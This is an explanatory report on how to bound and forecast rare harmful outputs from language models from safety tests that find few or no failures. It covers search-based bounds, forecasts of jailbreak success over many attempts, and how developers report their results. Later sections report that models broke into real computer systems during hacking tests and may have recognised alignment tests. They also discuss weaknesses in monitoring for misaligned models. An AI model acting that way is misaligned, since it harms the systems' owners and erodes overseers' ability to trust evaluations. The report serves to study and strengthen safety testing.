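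An upper bound on the failure rate requires a search for acceptable responses as well as harmful ones. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always extends the most probable unfinished text, and the judge classifies each response when it is complete. At any point, the total probability is divided among acceptable responses, harmful responses and text that the search has not resolved. The failure rate is at least the probability of the harmful responses, and at most that probability plus the probability of the unresolved text.

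In their toy example, someone asks a model for a command to list files. After eight steps, the search has found three acceptable commands, with probabilities of 30%, 18% and 10%, and one that would delete the user's files, with a probability of 9%. The remaining 33% is unresolved, so the model responds harmfully between 9% and 42% of the time.

The bounds are tight when the responses are short and predictable. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. One task tested whether a model would reveal an email address from a leaked collection in a response of at most 16 tokens. After an average of no more than 26 steps per prompt, the unresolved part averaged between 0.4% and 4.3%, depending on the model.

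The other tasks tested for insecure code and toxic text in responses of up to 32 tokens, and the unresolved part averaged roughly 20% to 40%. The search can continue to less probable text, but progress is slow. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Each search step runs the model once, as does each token in plain sampling. For comparison, the last column gives the 95% upper confidence bound from plain sampling that finds no failures in the same number of model runs, assuming 32 tokens per response.

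| Task and sampling settings | Search continues until no unfinished text is more likely than | Model runs per prompt | Average unresolved probability | Bound from a clean plain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, temperature 1 | 1 in 100 | 219 | 39% | 39% |
| Insecure code, temperature 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,161 | 25% | 8% |
| Insecure code, temperature 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,126 | 15% | 1.6% |
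| Insecure code, temperature 0.7, unlikely tokens removed | 1 in 1,000 | 305 | 1.1% | 28% |
| Toxic text, temperature 1 | 1 in 100 | 82 | 27% | 78% |
| Toxic text, temperature 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 561 | 22% | 16% |
| Toxic text, temperature 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 4,068 | 18% | 2.3% |
| Toxic text, temperature 0.7, unlikely tokens removed | 1 in 1,000 | 304 | 3.6% | 28% |

At temperature 1, a plain test that finds no harmful responses soon gives a much lower upper bound than the search does. The plain test's bound has a 5% chance of being below the true rate, while the search's bound is guaranteed. But a guarantee that no more than 15% of responses are harmful is rarely useful. If the part the search left unresolved for insecure code kept shrinking at the same pace, reducing it to 0.1% would take more than ten million times as much work.

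Wadhwa and colleagues report that their method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. The sampling method also had to give guarantees, so it counted only the probabilities of the distinct responses it had drawn instead of calculating an ordinary confidence bound, which would have been much tighter.

When the model runs at a lower temperature with unlikely tokens removed, the search is far better than plain sampling, because the model can produce fewer responses and the search can account for nearly all of them. Under greedy decoding there is only one response, so the result is exact. These guarantees apply only to the settings tested, and a user who downloads an open model can change those settings.

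Refusals are particularly hard to certify as safe because a model can word a refusal in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models on toxic requests and collected 404 cases in which the model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse. They could certify the answer as safe in only 46. In most of the rest, the probability was spread over many wordings, each too unlikely for the search to reach.

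A better search order would not solve this, because Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one piece of text at a time can resolve everything above a given probability in fewer steps. The number of steps depends on how widely the model's probability is spread across responses, and that spread grows quickly with length. If each token were equivalent to a fair choice between two options, there would be about 4 billion responses of 32 tokens and 10⁹⁰ of 300 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments also treat a response as complete at 32 tokens, so the guarantee does not cover harmful text that would have come later.

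### From one prompt to many

Evaluators can combine bounds for single prompts with ordinary sampling to cover a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the model responds unacceptably more than 10% of the time, and safe otherwise. This standard is lenient, since a "safe" prompt could still produce toxic text in one of every ten responses.

For toxic text from Qwen3-4B, they certified 54 of the 300 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and could not classify the other 104. They conclude with 95% confidence that at least 14% of prompts in the distribution are risky. This is again a lower bound on harm, because it treats every unclassified prompt as safe. Treating them all as risky gives an upper bound of about 58%. A developer would need the upper bound as evidence of safety, and it is high mainly because so many prompts are unclassified.

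*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. A tester represents the possible topics, questions or situations as a network of linked items. The program draws random parts of the network, turns them into prompts and calculates a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval from the results. Because the draws are independent, the tester does not have to correct for groups of similar prompts. Others can read the program to see exactly which prompts the result covers.

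Lumos gives upper and lower bounds on the average rate of acceptable behaviour over the distribution, at a stated level of confidence. The published findings show that harmful behaviour is present. Combined with BEAVER, Lumos showed with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. In another test, a model that interprets images gave wrong or unsafe driving advice for right turns in the rain at least 90% of the time.

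The same program could produce evidence of absence if the model showed no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate would be the same as for any other clean run of that length, so Lumos does not make rare failures easier to detect. It does make the sampling assumptions behind the bound explicit. It also needs only the model's responses, so testers can use it on a commercial model whose token probabilities they cannot see.

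## Forecasting failures at a larger scale than was tested

A test that finds no failures in 1,000 prompts is still compatible with about 3,000 failures a day if users send a million similar prompts a day. Simulating real use doesn't remove this problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour will be among realistic prompts, becomes less informative as the behaviour gets rarer.

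A count of failures leaves out how close the model came to failing on each prompt. If testers measure that, they can use how quickly the risk rises towards the worst prompts in the test to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

### Extending a line through the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues start with the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt and convert it into a score:

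ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Riskier prompts have higher scores. The two logarithms spread out the very small probabilities and keep every forecast from exceeding 100%.

The next step is to rank the prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, Jones and colleagues assume that about 1 prompt in 1,000 would score as high as the top one, 2 in 1,000 as high as the runner-up, and so on. If *S* is the share of all prompts that score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

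ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

They choose *a* and *b* to fit the ten highest scores, then extend the line to prompts too rare to have appeared in the test.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the top score by the same amount, which multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two thirds.

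| Number of prompts | −ln *p* of the riskiest | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The last three rows are forecasts of typical values. For example, a particular set of 100,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one at 1.7% or above.

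The same line also gives the chance that somebody will see a failure. If testers sent 1,000 of these prompts once each, the chance would be about 0.1%. If users sent 100,000, it would be about 12%, and for a million, about 74%. Testers who only counted failures would almost certainly find none, but they could predict the higher risk at larger scale by measuring elicitation probabilities on the same prompts.

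The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random numbers tends towards one of three families of distributions, much as their average tends towards the bell curve. For one of these families, the Gumbel, the logarithm of *S* falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue for this family by a loose analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main evidence for the line is how well it predicts.

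### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used up to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of this work, *p* was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful response.

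Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

Underestimates are the more dangerous errors, and 34% of the forecasts were underestimates. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time. This suggests that the scores of ordinary prompts are of little use for predicting those of extreme ones.

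In the experiment most relevant to negative results, Jones and colleagues used only tests in which no prompt crossed a chosen danger threshold, such as a 50% chance of producing a key word from the harmful sentence. They then forecast how rare prompts above the threshold would be. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while forecasts based on the bell curve were wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more.

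The forecasts were less useful for choosing between two automated attackers, a cheap one and a better but more expensive one. They were right 63% of the time about which attacker would find the riskier prompt for the same money, compared with 54% for always choosing the same attacker. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

None of these experiments extrapolated more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but a small error in the slope has a larger effect the further the line is extended. In the example above, if the true factor were 0.8 instead of two thirds, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would have an elicitation probability of 0.3%, not 1.7%.

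Angell and colleagues avoid the line altogether. If *F*(τ) is the share of tested prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that *n* new prompts include at least one above τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the tested prompts are above τ, for example, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts different wordings of nearly every request in both groups. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst prompt tested. For any τ above that level, *F*(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, however many prompts users send.

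### Rare kinds of prompt that the test missed

The straight-line method did less well in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). Schwarzer and Niekum took real messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

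Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. One is chance, which tends to make forecasts too high. The method treats the top score among 1,000 prompts as a 1-in-1,000 event, but it is typically rarer, at about 1 in 1,800. The assumed rarity of the tenth-highest score is much more accurate. The fitted line therefore overstates how fast risk grows with scale, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated risk more often than they underestimated it.

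The true relationship may also be curved. The forecast will be too low if risk grows faster among the rarest prompts than the line implies, and too high if it grows more slowly.

The remaining cause, a rare kind of prompt that the test misses, always leads to underestimates. Suppose 1 prompt in 20,000 belongs to a kind that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including none of them. The fitted line would then describe only the other prompts, and might forecast a 1.7% failure probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts, when about five of them would make the model fail every time. No method of fitting the line can correct this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. The same problem may help explain why the WildChat forecasts did worse, since real users' messages are probably more varied than prompts that one model wrote from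 the same instructions.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by training the model to make the forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the deployment results from the test results, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. On the toxic messages, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts and reduced the total squared error by a factor of about three.

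A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and trained it without their usual safeguards against increasing the risk. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by discarding any training signal that would make a prompt riskier, and it greatly reduced the risk of leaks.

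### Forecasting the effect of more attempts

An attacker who wants a particular answer can try repeatedly, using the same prompt or random variations of it. The attack success rate after *N* attempts, ASR@*N*, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of *N* attempts works. A red team that made 100 attempts at each request might want to know what ASR@10,000 would be.

Forecasting from each request's observed success rate will usually make the overall forecast too low. If 2 of 100 attempts worked, the chance that at least one of 10,000 will work is practically 100%. But if none of the 100 worked, the forecast is zero, even though the true rate could easily be 1 in 1,000.

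Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that allows for such requests. They assume that the chances of success on different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A request with chance θ survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaged over the Beta distribution, this is approximately a constant times *N* to the power −α when *N* is large. Dividing the result for *N* attempts by the result for a smaller number *n* removes the constant, which leaves

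ASR@*N* = 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose attacks succeed on 20% of requests within 100 attempts, and α is 0.3. Going to 10,000 attempts multiplies the share of requests still unbroken by (100/10,000)^0.3, or about 0.25. That share falls from 80% to about 20%, so the forecast success rate is about 80%. The shortcut assumes that *n* is much larger than β, but β would have to be about 91 here, which is close to the 100 attempts tested. The full Beta formula gives a success rate of 76%.

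A larger α means that success grows faster with more attempts. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, which contradicts their formula.)

To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The 12 errors in their results table average 1.66 percentage points, although their introduction gives 1.25. The obvious method was wrong by an average of 12.04 points. Nine of SABER's 12 predictions were too low, the worst by six points, and two were too high.

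The experiments also show that single-attempt success rates can mislead a red team about which attack is more effective over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that used a specially trained model did better on the first attempt than one that made random changes to the text. The random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained-model attack. Repeating the trained-model attack added less because it worked very well on some requests and hardly ever on others.

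### Whether the growth follows a fixed law

The idea of a fixed exponent predates SABER. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues found that −ln(ASR@*N*) fell roughly as a power of *N*, where ASR@*N* is the attack success rate after *N* attempts. When the success rate is close to 100%, this is nearly the same as SABER's rule, and the Beta distribution offers an explanation for the power law.

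However, the exponent may not be fixed. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested two small Qwen models on 10,000 random variations of each of 400 AdvBench requests. On one model, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of unbroken requests by a fifth if the exponent is 0.1, but by 99% if it is 2. A forecast that uses the exponent from the first few attempts could therefore make a model look far more resistant than it is.

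Biroli's alternative assumes that the logarithm of each request's chance of success follows a bell curve. When Biroli used 100 variations to predict the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 variations, the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2. Predictions from SABER's Beta distribution were wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one model and about 2 on the other.

The main judge in these tests was poor. People checked a sample of the responses it had flagged from one model and considered only 14% harmful, so the rates don't measure real harm. However, Biroli's predictions were also more accurate than SABER's with a stricter judge, whose flags people agreed with 79% of the time.

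With only 400 requests, the survival rate eventually depends on the hardest one alone, because attackers have succeeded on all the others. Success then seems to grow much faster. Biroli thinks this explains why another group found that growth switches from a power law to an exponential. Forecasts for a large number of attempts therefore need many different requests as well as many attempts at each.

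### When prompts change or attackers adapt

These forecasts all assume that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A mismatch affects a forecast of the worst case even more than a forecast of the average, because the worst case depends on the rarest prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be nearly identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the number of prompts is large enough. In their password experiment, drawing test prompts only from the mildest type of attack raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8.

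The methods also assume that attackers do not learn from their failures. SABER assumes every attempt at a given request has the same chance of success, and Biroli excludes attacks such as PAIR, which revise a prompt after each response. An attacker who discovers on the 50th attempt what makes the model comply may succeed on nearly every attempt after that. No one could predict this from the first 49 results, so a low forecast for 10,000 random variations does not rule out a skilled person succeeding within a hundred tries.

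### What a forecast can do with no failures at all

If every attempt at every request fails, SABER has almost nothing to work with. Any Beta distribution concentrated close enough to zero makes such a result nearly certain, and the data give no reason to prefer one to another. With ASR@*n* at zero, the rule becomes

ASR@*N* = 1 − (*n*/*N*)^α

so the forecast depends entirely on α, which the data no longer determine. After 100 failed attempts per request, an α of 0.01 gives a forecast of 4.5% for 10,000 attempts, and an α of 1 gives 99%. Borrowing α from other attacks doesn't narrow this much. The values that Feng and colleagues fitted to their 12 combinations ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, which would give forecasts from 50% to 99.9%.

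Some requests may also be impossible to break with a given attack, for instance because a filter always blocks the answer. Feng and colleagues show how to include a share of such requests in the statistical model, so that the success rate levels off below 100%. But after 100 failed attempts, we can't tell whether a request is unbreakable or would be broken once in 10,000 tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes applying SABER to data in which many requests had withstood all 100 attempts. Even with a share of unbreakable requests included, the model fitted badly, because attempts succeeded almost every time on some requests and only rarely on many others.

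The bootstrap, a common way to calculate margins of error, can conceal how little an all-zero result establishes. It draws new samples from the observed data and checks how much the answer varies. If the data contain only zeros, every new sample does too, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports such an interval alongside the exact upper bound of 3.6%.

That upper bound is valid, but it can't replace a forecast. If a hundred attempts at one request all fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 3%. At that rate, another hundred attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound therefore doesn't rule out likely success even for an attacker who makes only as many attempts as the testers did, let alone one who makes a hundred times as many.

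The straight-line method has the same difficulty if testers estimate elicitation probabilities by counting. A prompt with no observed failures gets an estimate of zero, which has no finite score, and fitting the line requires ten finite scores. When Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 responses per prompt, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced any harmful response. The forecasts were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the true worst case, but they depended on observing some failures.

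To forecast from a test with no failures, testers need a measure that varies even when the model always refuses. They can get one from token probabilities by writing a harmful response themselves, such as the first sentence of a fraudulent email, and calculating how likely the model was to produce it after each prompt. With ordinary sampling this probability is always above zero, so 100 failed attacks yield 100 different scores. Calculating each score takes only one pass through the model, instead of thousands of sampled responses.

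The drawback is that one sentence represents every harmful response. Its probability can be far below the total probability of a harmful response, because the model could word the same email in many other ways. Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of a single key word after the harmful sentence had begun. These probabilities are higher, but they reflect a real attack only if the attacker can write the start of the model's response.

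Scores based on the first few words of a response can miss failures that come later. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled longer responses from a model that was supposed to protect a password, it leaked the password 388 times. In 170 of those cases the leak came only after the first token, so a score based on that token alone would have missed it. Models that reason before answering are also harder to score, because the probability of an answer depends on which chain of reasoning the model happens to produce.

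Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentence with their importance sampling estimates, which cover harmful responses in any wording. This would bring the forecast closer to the risk that matters, but if an estimate missed a route to harm, both it and the forecast would be too low.

Outside red teams usually can't make these measurements. If a developer reports only that 1,000 prompts produced no failures, nobody else can tell whether the riskiest prompt had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing one. Publishing the ten highest elicitation probabilities and the method used to measure them would let others make their own forecasts.

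## What published negative results say and leave out

A reader needs the numbers of trials and failures to calculate even the simplest upper confidence bound, but developers have rarely published both. Kaur reviewed nine documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described their leading models, and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the nine documents reported how strongly outcomes were correlated within groups of related trials.

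The complete result is presumably Anthropic's figure of four failures in 328 prompts for Claude 2, because Kaur describes both numbers as exact. If so, none of the documents contains a clean result that a reader could turn into a bound. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so practice may have changed since.

A percentage alone doesn't show how many failures occurred or how many trials were run. A harm rate of 0% could mean no failures in 50 trials, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the true rate, or none in 50,000, which gives 0.006%. Rounding can also hide failures, since a developer who saw 24 in 50,000 trials could truthfully report a rate of 0.0%.

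### What a complete report would contain

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries that serve five purposes. A developer would fill it in for each model and each category of harm.

| Purpose | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Define the test | The harm and the threat it represents; the method of attack; whether a trial is a prompt, a campaign or a repetition |
| Count the evidence | Trials; failures; responses per prompt; the correlation within groups of prompts; the effective sample size |
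| Limit the failure rate | The exact upper confidence bound; a second bound that allows for groups of similar prompts; the smallest effect the test was meant to detect; the chance of detecting it |
| Weigh the result | How often the attack succeeds on unsafe models and on acceptable ones; the evidence per trial; the likelihood ratio; the target ratio, with the costs and starting odds behind it |
| Show how far it extends | How closely the prompts match those in use; whether rewording changes the outcome; how well new kinds of attack work; whether the failure may be too rare for any feasible test; the strongest claim the evidence supports |

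Developers could publish the counts and the exact bound immediately, because they already have that data when they run an evaluation. Kaur says the same of every entry in the template, which is too optimistic. Developers can't tell from a clean run how outcomes are correlated, and estimating an attack's success rates or comparing the prompts with real attacks would take new research.

The strongest claim a clean result supports also depends on which failure rate the developer worries about. After 520 clean trials, Kaur would let a developer claim a tenfold reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe if "unsafe" means failing on 1% of requests. If it means failing on 1 in 10,000, the developer may report only the upper bound. Nobody knows the true rate in advance, so a developer who chose the definition after seeing the results could always choose 1%. Kaur therefore wants developers to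 register, before testing, the harms, the rates they hope to detect and how they will decide.

When a failure may be too rare to test for, Kaur thinks the developer should say that clean results cannot establish safety and should name the other evidence it relies on.

### Rewriting "no harmful outputs were observed"

Suppose a developer runs AdvBench once and writes: "No harmful outputs were observed." The sentence is true, but it invites readers to conclude more than the test showed. With invented test settings filled in, the claim that the data support would read something like this:

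> We sent the model each of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests once, at temperature 1 and with the product's usual safeguards, and our judge flagged none of the responses. If the requests are independent draws from a larger population of similar ones, we can be 95% confident that the judge would flag no more than 1 in 174 responses to requests from that population.

Readers of the longer version can see what they would need to check. For example, if the judge detects only 80% of harmful responses, the bound on truly harmful responses rises to 1 in 139. Readers can also see that the developer sent plain requests, so the result does not bound how often a jailbreak would work.

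### Disclosures from 2026

Some recent disclosures include how much testing was done. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, contributed summaries of its tests to two Anthropic system cards in September 2026. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) reports that it had access for ten business days and used five tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also had ten business days, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR discloses in both summaries that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

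These tests measured how well the models could do AI research, not whether their safeguards could be broken. The Opus 5.5 summary adds that METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The scope is stated clearly enough that readers should not take the absence of reported jailbreaks as evidence that the models resist them.

An earlier METR evaluation shows how to report an inconclusive test. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR concluded that the tasks could not establish an upper limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects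 lasting several weeks, but it based this on all the available evidence, including trends across earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

Anthropic published a negative result with very large numbers the same autumn. Its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, after a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident.

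Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Applying the rule of three to zero new incidents in 481 million transcripts would give a rate of less than 1 in 160 million, but that figure would mean very little. Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, and a transcript in which the model had no internet access could not contain this kind of incident. The first search missed the fourth incident because it was not in the 141,000 transcripts covered, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed it.

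Finding the four known incidents again is better evidence, because they served as positive controls. But four detections out of four are still compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside company and involved the same kind of mistake, so they provide little evidence about whether the search would recognise a different kind of break-in.

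### When two success rates are comparable

Readers often want to know whether one model is safer than another, or whether a new version improves on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates:

- Conceptual coherence: the two rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare.
- Measurement validity: each test measures its quantity accurately.

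They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that more patients would not fix.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published evaluation of 17 jailbreaks. The evaluators tried each jailbreak about 50 times on every request, but for the baseline they sent the unaltered request only once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best jailbreak on 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times at a temperature of 2, 83% of the requests succeeded. Many of the jailbreaks had scored below 60% in the original evaluation. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage seems to have come from the extra tries.

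The same evaluation had trouble with the second condition. Some of its supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They considered only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable, but a model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe.

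An inconsistent judge can also create a difference between two equally unsafe models. If α is the true rate of harmful responses, the rate that the judge reports is, on average,

(share of harmful responses it flags) × α + (share of harmless responses it flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both respond harmfully half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. The judge flags 76% of model A's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for model B. The reported rates of harmful responses are therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, although the models are equally unsafe. In practice, researchers testing Claude 2.1 found a similar problem: their judges often mistook one of its safe ways of responding for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

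The same conditions apply when both reported rates are zero. Suppose two developers each test 100 requests and report an attack success rate of 0%, but one sampled a single response per request and the other sampled 392. A model with a 1% chance of failing on each response would pass the first test 37% of the time and almost never pass the second.

A judge that reports zero failures has raised no false alarms, but it may have missed real failures. If it recognises 90% of one model's harmful responses and 30% of another's, 520 trials with no reported failures put an upper bound of 0.64% on the first model's true failure rate and 1.9% on the second's.

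Even with identical tests and a perfect judge, zero failures from two models does not show that they are equally safe. If one model failed on 1 request in 1,000 and the other never failed, both would pass all 520 trials 59% of the time. The results would support the same upper bound on each model's failure rate, but they could not rank the models.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses negative results as part of a longer argument. One section considers whether misaligned models, those with aims their developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. It argues that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),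 says that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

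The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says it did not change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

A reviewer can agree with a conclusion without thinking that the test could have shown it to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer is already 95% sure that the risk is low, based on the model's limited capabilities alone. Suppose also that Anthropic's assessment would certainly look reassuring if the risk were low, and would look reassuring 90% of the time even if it were high. A reassuring result then reduces the probability of a high risk only from 5% to 4.5%. If the assessment would look reassuring only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the same result would reduce that probability to 0.5%. In both cases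 the reviewer would agree that the risk is low, but in the first the assessment would have added almost no evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited, but warned that the evaluations could miss some misaligned reasoning. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since the model might have recognised the tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

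An argument from limited capabilities also gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR had access to much more of Anthropic's internal data and again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a future model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety will have to depend much more on tests and safeguards, and METR was not confident that the tests would detect a higher risk.

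### Whether red teaming should count as assurance

Negative results matter to governments as well as developers. Kaur writes that regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight. CSET objects to treating red teaming as assurance at all. A developer that promises to "red-team this AI model for safety" means it will try to measure how safe the model is, but people often hear a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. Michael Feffer and colleagues had similarly warned in 2024 that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that look protective but do little to protect anyone.

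CSET's best argument is that the developer makes most of the choices that determine the result. The developer predicts which harms matter, picks the testers and decides what they should look for, and outsiders usually see too little to judge how well the testers did their job. Suppose a developer can hire a red team that breaks 90% of unsafe models or one that breaks 20%. The first team would find nothing in 10% of unsafe models, and the second would find nothing in 80%. If the developer reports only that a red team found nothing, outsiders can't tell which team it hired, and hiring the weaker one gives it a better chance of good publicity.

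CSET would like testers to be able to show that one system went through a better red-teaming exercise than another. It suggests measuring how much testers must change a prompt to get past the safeguards of different versions of a model. This could reveal gradual progress, but it gives no figure for a version that nobody manages to break. CSET also suggests limited releases to real users, which would help testers learn what prompts people send.

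Kaur agrees with much of this criticism but thinks discarding clean results would be a mistake. A regulator who ignored 520 independent trials without a failure would throw away real evidence against a common flaw. Kaur compares AI testing to early drug approvals, in which regulators treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, regulators kept trials but required them to be large enough for the claims companies wanted to make.

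The comparison with medicine also supports some of CSET's concerns. Doctors accept an indirect measure, such as blood pressure, only if it predicts the outcome patients care about. Kaur applies the same standard to benchmarks, so a precise failure rate on test prompts is useful only to the extent that it predicts failures in actual use.

Publishing the template would answer part of CSET's objection. Readers who knew that a red team breaks only 20% of unsafe models would know that its failure to break a model divides the odds that the model is unsafe by at most 1.25. The stronger team's failure could divide them by up to ten. CSET limits its criticism to current red-teaming practice, and Kaur's audit suggests that the criticism described that practice fairly until at least mid-2025. Better reporting could fix much of the problem for common failures, but a test for very rare ones would be too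 small even if it were fully reported.

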